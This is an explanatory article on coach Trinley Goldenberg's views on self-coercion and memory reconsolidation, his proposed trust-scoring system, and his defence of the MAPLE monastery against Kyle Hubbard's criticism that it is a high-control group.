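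Greenberg sometimes bargains with himself, promising himself something fun after 20 minutes on the form. Goldenberg judged this approach by imagining another person offering you the deal. You might accept now and then, but you would tire of somebody who constantly bargained you into things you didn't want to do. He considered bargaining a reasonable fallback when you can't find a way to want the task.

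They also discussed temptation bundling, which means pairing a chore with a treat. Greenberg allows himself a certain fun activity only on the treadmill. Goldenberg saw little coercion in adding the fun, but thought banning it everywhere else could be quite coercive. Greenberg pointed out that without the ban he would do the fun activity and skip the treadmill. Goldenberg conceded this, and said how coercive the ban was depended on whether any part of Greenberg minded it.

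He gave versions of that answer to most of the examples, because he regards coercion as a mindset, and two people can use the same technique in different mindsets. That is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because if a technique stops working, he can say the person was using it coercively. One LessWrong commenter proposed a more usable standard: look for the least coercive plan that still achieves the goal. Goldenberg thought this was a decent standard, but warned that coercion can build up if you keep overruling the same wish.

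Goldenberg and Greenberg disagreed about how many values people have. Goldenberg found only ten or fifteen values among his clients, which he could sort into about four groups, while Greenberg found many more in his own work. Goldenberg suggested that his method traces emotions and may miss values that people hold intellectually. He later added that he digs deeper than a poll can. The exercise may also explain the difference, because if you keep asking people for a deeper reason until the answer feels good, many will end up at "love" or "safety", whatever they started with.

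Goldenberg conceded that giving up self-coercion isn't worthwhile for everyone. He said somebody like Elon Musk, who cares most about impact and already gets a great deal done by self-coercion, might lose more time learning a new system than they would gain. He recommended the change to people who procrastinate, burn out or loathe themselves. In a LessWrong post he also advised against experimenting while living pay cheque to pay cheque in a job you hate. He wrote that he wouldn't press a button that removed everyone's self-coercion unless it also gave them something better, because otherwise they would be worse off.

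When a reader asked about his results, Goldenberg said he had been more productive, and more consistently so, for about two and a half years, but that the approach would probably make some people less productive. He later wrote that he was studying "skillful coercive motivation" and was surprised by how much its advocates rely on faith in a higher power. So he came to think that people can force themselves well or badly, which is more believable than the view that forcing yourself is always bad.

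### Memory reconsolidation

Sometimes finding a good reason isn't enough, because an old belief keeps making the task painful. Goldenberg then uses memory reconsolidation, an idea from the book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* that he also used in his habit app. It is supposed to change the old memory itself before the brain stores it again. Psychologists once assumed that long-term memories were permanent, so a therapist could only help a client build a stronger response to compete with them.

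Goldenberg describes three steps, while warning that his version is simplified and not fully true:

1. Activate the old emotional response.
2. Keep it active while also experiencing something that contradicts it.
3. Learn a new way of seeing the matter while the memory is still changeable, which he puts at 30 minutes to three hours.

His example is a person who believes "I'm stupid". They recall a time at school when they got a question wrong and everybody laughed, and let themselves feel that this proves they're stupid. While they still feel this, they also experience the other conclusion they could have drawn, that they were young and didn't know the answer. Then they look back through their life and collect memories of being clever.

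He contrasts this with a crude form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a person responds to the thought "I'm stupid" by thinking "I'm amazing" each time. He admits that the difference is subtle and that some CBT therapists may be doing what he does. The University of Arizona's *Therapeutic Implications of Memory Reconsolidation*, a lecture by supporters of the theory, also says that reconsolidation can happen in CBT, though the therapist isn't aiming for it.

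It is hard to challenge a belief without shutting down the feeling behind it. People rarely change their minds when their views are attacked immediately, and Goldenberg thinks the same happens within one person. His "reconsolidation pyramid" therefore starts with acceptance. At the bottom, you welcome the feeling and look for the sense in it. Higher up, you question it, then argue with it, and near the top you may even scream it down. Sometimes acceptance is enough, because you already knew the belief was false but had always pushed it away before you could compare it with what you knew.

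### How good is the evidence?

The laboratory effect is well established in animals. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone. Later they played the tone again and injected the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats then feared the tone much less. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone again stayed afraid, so the reminder had made the memory vulnerable to the drug.

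Human results are less consistent. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that a brief reminder before a session of unlearning stopped a conditioned fear from coming back. In 2020 Chalkia and colleagues repeated the procedure and found no lasting benefit. In a 2018 review of the human research, James Elsey, Vanessa van Ast and Merel Kindt found many results that fit reconsolidation, but also inconsistent ones, and other explanations that nobody had ruled out. A person who stops showing fear may have a changed memory, or an intact memory and a new response that overrides it.

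Therapists who use the theory go well beyond these experiments. Bruce Ecker, who co-wrote *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, developed Coherence Therapy with Laurel Hulley. Ecker (2014) recalls that they identified its central steps in their clinical work and published them in 1995. He later read laboratory research from 2004 and recognised what he took to be the same process. The match is interesting, but the therapy did not come out of the neuroscience, and Ecker already had a method to defend when he noticed the match.

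The analogy is also less exact than it seems. The website Coherence Therapy gives the example of somebody who has learned to expect a shock with a blue light. That expectation is contradicted only when the light goes off without a shock, because until then the shock may still come. What counts as a contradiction therefore depends on exactly what the person learned. This supports Goldenberg's preference for "I just didn't know the answer" over "I'm amazing", which doesn't address what the child concluded from the laughter. But experimenters know what their subjects learned because they taught it to them, while a coach has to work it out from a client's memories and may be wrong.

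In *Erasing Problematic Emotional Learnings*, Ecker lists procrastination, perfectionism and indecision among the problems for Coherence Therapy to treat, along with hallucinations, fidgeting and trouble with singing. He points readers to a collection of published cases. Such cases can show that a client improved, but not that reconsolidation caused the improvement or that another treatment would have done worse.

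Goldenberg's own evidence is even weaker. He told Greenberg that clients typically have one to three "reconsolidation moments" in a two-hour session. He can see that a client feels different, but not whether a memory has changed. He gave no figures on how many clients still felt different months later or procrastinated less.

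## What has he said about existential risk, and why does he defend MAPLE?

Goldenberg believes one root cause of existential risk is the human mind. He thinks rationalists were right to look there, but that their methods aren't enough and monastic training can do better. He makes this case in *The Case for MAPLE* (2026), a LessWrong post defending the monastery where he had lived for more than five years. He had described some of the underlying ideas on Clearer Thinking in 2022.

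### What MAPLE does

Soryu Forall, a Buddhist teacher who trained in monasteries across Asia, founded MAPLE more than 15 years ago. Residents spend about a week of each month on silent retreat. The rest of the time, they combine meditation with jobs in the non-profit, such as fundraising, accounting and cooking. Goldenberg said on Clearer Thinking that MAPLE had about 30 residents. Kyle Hubbard, a former resident who now criticises MAPLE, puts the current number at about ten.

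The training aims at two qualities. Goldenberg described "awakening" as wisdom and love, which let you see what is best for everything, and "responsibility" as power and love, which means having the skill and resources to do it.

The link to AI is that somebody has to know what a powerful AI should do. One defender of MAPLE argued on LessWrong that mathematicians may find a way to align AI but are confused about what is good, and that mathematics can express harmful aims as well as wholesome ones. *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, a former resident's post, describes the monastery's thesis as training "saints" who can face existential risk. A commenter on that post objected that these saints would not be famous, powerful or especially skilled, so it is unclear how they would make much difference. Jobs at MAPLE may build some skill, but helping to run a small monastery is limited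 preparation for influencing how large companies build AI.

### Heaven and enlightenment

When Goldenberg's clients trace a motive to its deepest level, he says, they usually want one of two things. "Enlightenment-oriented" people want an inner sense that everything is connected and all right, whatever the world is like. "Heaven-oriented" people want the same peace, but they want to reach it by changing the world until everyone's needs are met. Either kind may want this mainly for themselves or for everyone, and Goldenberg gave an example of each combination:

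| | For oneself | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Galt's Gulch, the private refuge in Ayn Rand's fiction | The Christian heaven |
| Enlightenment | Buddhist schools in which each person seeks nirvana alone | Mahayana Buddhism, whose followers delay their final enlightenment to help all others reach it |

He placed MAPLE mostly in the last group, with some elements of heaven. He also said the groups are really spectrums, and that one person can have parts that want different things.

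He uses the distinction in coaching to avoid offering the wrong remedy. Telling a heaven-oriented part of somebody to feel blissful now won't satisfy it if the world stays the same, and changing the world is a poor long-term strategy for a part that only wants to feel better. He also uses the distinction to settle arguments in which one person says "I just want to be happy" and another insists that they really want a better world. The categories are rough, but they give a coach reason to check what a client wants before trying to help.

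One of his more speculative claims is that people who think they care only about themselves often turn out to have a plan that includes everyone, such as securing their own surroundings first so they can help all beings later. Greenberg objected that people really differ in how much they care about strangers. Goldenberg agreed, but said people are sometimes mistaken about themselves.

He also passed on a conjecture from the organisation Leverage Research that nobody can hold a set of beliefs in which their deepest goal is unreachable. He didn't know whether it was true, but said that if it is, it would explain why Buddhists believe in rebirth until enlightenment, why Christians believe in heaven, and why some people later put the same faith in science. It would also give anyone with a plan to save the world a reason to distrust their confidence in it.

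### A system for scaling trust

In 2022 Goldenberg was working on software to help people find projects and colleagues they could trust. He agreed with Forall that it had become less clear which authorities deserve trust, and he thought this made it harder for large groups to act together. Greenberg wondered whether the old authorities had ever deserved that trust. MAPLE seemed to Goldenberg to be good at recognising people of good character and fairly good at giving them suitable jobs, but he couldn't see how it did this, so he couldn't simply copy the method on a larger scale.

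Under his proposal, a project would have to pass a test of character and a test of effectiveness. The character test starts with a few people the designers already trust. These people admit and rate others, who rate others in turn, and a method like PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, turns the ratings into scores. For the effectiveness test, participants forecast how many lives the project will save or take, and how. When the project ends, a trusted person assesses what happened, and the forecasts of those who were accurate count for more next time. A cryptocurrency would go to people who propose good ideas, forecast well and carry out projects. Goldenberg hoped this would give more money to people with wisdom and love, and not just to the powerful.

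He gave no formula, but a small example shows how the character scores could work. Suppose the designers trust only Ana at the start, Ana endorses Ben, and Ben endorses Chloe. A walker starts at Ana and, at each step, has an 80% chance of following an endorsement and a 20% chance of returning to Ana. If the current person endorses nobody, the walker always returns to Ana. Each person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them in the long run.

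| | Chloe endorses nobody | Chloe and Dan endorse each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 41% | 20% |
| Ben | 33% | 16% |
| Chloe | 26% | 36% |
| Dan | 0% | 28% |

In the left-hand column, Chloe gets a decent score even though Ana has never met her, because Ana trusts Ben's judgement. In the right-hand column, Chloe and her friend Dan have agreed to endorse each other. The walker keeps moving between them, so Chloe overtakes Ana without doing anything to deserve it. If Ben had never endorsed Chloe, she and Dan would both score zero, however much they praised each other. A dishonest clique therefore needs one careless endorsement to score above zero.

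When Greenberg raised this problem of collusion, Goldenberg answered that people had already done a lot of work on it for the tools his team was using, and that much of the rest would come from seeing how the system failed. He called the whole problem "very hard, if not impossible" and expected to get most things wrong at first, but thought even a 0.1% improvement would be worth building on.

Greenberg also pointed out that somebody has to measure how well each project went. Goldenberg agreed that this takes a trusted judge. He said there were ways around the problem for projects that are harder to evaluate, but didn't describe them. Measurement is the more serious difficulty for existential risk. If a project reduces the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%, humanity will probably survive with or without it, and no judge can observe how many lives it saved. The forecasts would work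 much better for something like a vaccination campaign.

The system was still a plan in April 2022, and it is unclear whether anyone built it.

### Hubbard's criticism

Hubbard lived at MAPLE from May 2020 and left in September 2023 along with several others, including the executive director. In 2026 Hubbard published a long letter calling MAPLE a "high-control group", a term the letter mostly uses instead of "cult". The letter follows a model by Steven Hassan, a counsellor who left the Unification Church. Hassan's model sorts methods of control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion.

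According to Hubbard, most residents slept about six hours a night, and about five on retreat. In Hubbard's account, Forall alternated between praise and public humiliation, treated distrust of him as a delusion that residents should meditate away, and portrayed critics who left as traitors. Hubbard also says that MAPLE now records residents' private interviews with Forall, and that in 2023 Forall abruptly narrowed MAPLE's mission to AI, aiming for a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery".

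The most alarming figure in the letter is Hubbard's estimate that about five residents had some form of psychosis over about five years. Hubbard divides this by the roughly 35 people who lived there at the time to get 14%, and compares that with a lifetime rate of about 3% for US adults. The comparison is unsound. Residents came and went, so more than 35 people were at risk and the true share would be lower. But it also compares a few years at MAPLE with a whole lifetime elsewhere, which makes MAPLE look better than it should. Hubbard admits to being unsure about individual cases and could not survey former residents systematically, but five cases would still be a lot for so small a community.

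Hubbard also credits MAPLE with great benefits, including lasting friendships, freedom from addictions and spiritual insight. Hubbard calls going there the best decision of a lifetime and leaving the second best. This praise makes the letter more credible than a wholly hostile one would be. Another former resident, who has more sympathy for MAPLE's approach, wrote that the letter's factual claims seemed broadly true but disliked some of its tone and implications.

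At least one episode is in dispute. Hubbard says that when a well-known teacher who had helped found MAPLE demanded changes, Forall called a meeting and attacked the teacher's integrity. A commenter who was there remembers that Forall welcomed the recommendations and asked residents to consider them, and that they then adopted some. Hubbard replied that the request was largely rhetorical. A recording could settle much of this, and the commenter mentioned checking one. MAPLE has published an official response to the letter.

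### Goldenberg's defence

Goldenberg posted his own answer on 15 November 2026 as Trinley Goldenberg, the name that the mr-hire account now carries. His case has three parts:

1. A fundamental bias keeps existential risk going, and the people who work on existential risk neglect it.
2. The solution is spiritual attainment of the kind that monastic traditions cultivate, especially Buddhist ones, and the world needs a new monastery that can address current problems such as AI.
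3. MAPLE is doing a great job of being that monastery, and the harsh criticisms of it are "spurious or confused".

He asks readers not to skip to the third part, because it depends on the other two. But someone could accept the first two and still reject the third. MAPLE could be doing neglected work and still be harming its residents. If the world badly needs such a monastery, it matters even more that this one is well run.

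Goldenberg discloses that he has been head of operations as well as a resident, and that he will leave in a few months. His time as head of marketing falls within the same five years. He writes that he needs nothing more from MAPLE and that staying silent would have been easier, since the post could hurt his job prospects. That makes a financial motive unlikely, although anyone who has spent five years in a community will find that community hard to judge.

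In the comments on Hubbard's letter, he also objected to its account of the "cyborgregore", MAPLE's word for the collective mind of all AI systems. Hubbard had written that Forall claimed to have read this mind and found that it was suffering. Goldenberg replied that the word is a useful name for something real and doesn't refer to a mystical being. Hubbard agreed that people can discuss the idea without mysticism and changed "deity" to "entity" in the letter, but maintained that Forall had claimed direct contact. Goldenberg's reply defends the concept but doesn't address whether Forall made that claim.

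He had defended MAPLE before. Around 2022 he replied to HS2021, a former apprentice who had accused MAPLE's California branch of serious misconduct (*All of HS2021's Comments + Replies*). He said he couldn't provide context for events he hadn't witnessed, but could describe the training in Vermont and what the organisation was doing to improve. He considered Forall responsible for what had happened, in the sense that Forall could have caused a different outcome, and said the same of everyone else in the situation. HS2021 rejected this definition of responsibility. It leaves out the most important question, which is who should answer for the harm, and Goldenberg treated accountability as a separate matter.

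A longer reply in the same exchange is almost certainly his too, since it covers the topics he had offered to discuss. It describes three decision-making roles at MAPLE that keep each other in check, a board that could be more active, and clear warnings to participants before each retreat. It also says MAPLE was starting to interview former residents about their experiences. These are probably the interviews Hubbard describes, in which a resident spoke to eleven people and reported both real benefits and recurring harms. Hubbard says Forall dismissed the report months later as lacking clarity.

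In earlier posts on organisations, Goldenberg advised groups to let anyone apply the norms to anyone and to be open about what people say, though he later stopped recommending radical transparency for most organisations. His advice about norms suggests a good test for this disagreement, which is whether a MAPLE resident can hold the head teacher to the rules. The 2022 reply suggests that at least the other two leaders can. Hubbard says they could not, and quotes Forall as saying, "This is a dictatorship, and I'm the dictator."

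### Could such a place produce good safety research?

Leaving aside whether MAPLE is a cult, several commenters asked whether its methods could work. One argued that the conditions Hubbard describes are very unlikely to produce good AI safety research, or good intellectual work of most kinds. The commenter also said that abusive groups often present obedience as necessary for a good cause. Another reader asked whether MAPLE had planned to hire AI researchers or buy computing clusters for its superintelligence, and over what period.

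The more sympathetic former resident replied that, given what MAPLE believes about the danger to the world, its behaviour is largely reasonable. Others answered that you could say this of almost any group, including Heaven's Gate, the UFO religion whose members killed themselves in 1997. One commenter made a more useful comparison with the army, which people often join because they want it to change them. On that view, strict control isn't a fault in itself, and a newcomer should ask whether this particular teacher and system will change them for the better. The commenter thought MAPLE didn't look great by that standard.

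Goldenberg could answer that MAPLE mainly produces wiser people, not research papers, which fits the first two parts of his case. But people who have overcome a deep bias should be quicker than others to notice when their own teacher is wrong, and Hubbard says residents learned to suppress such doubts.
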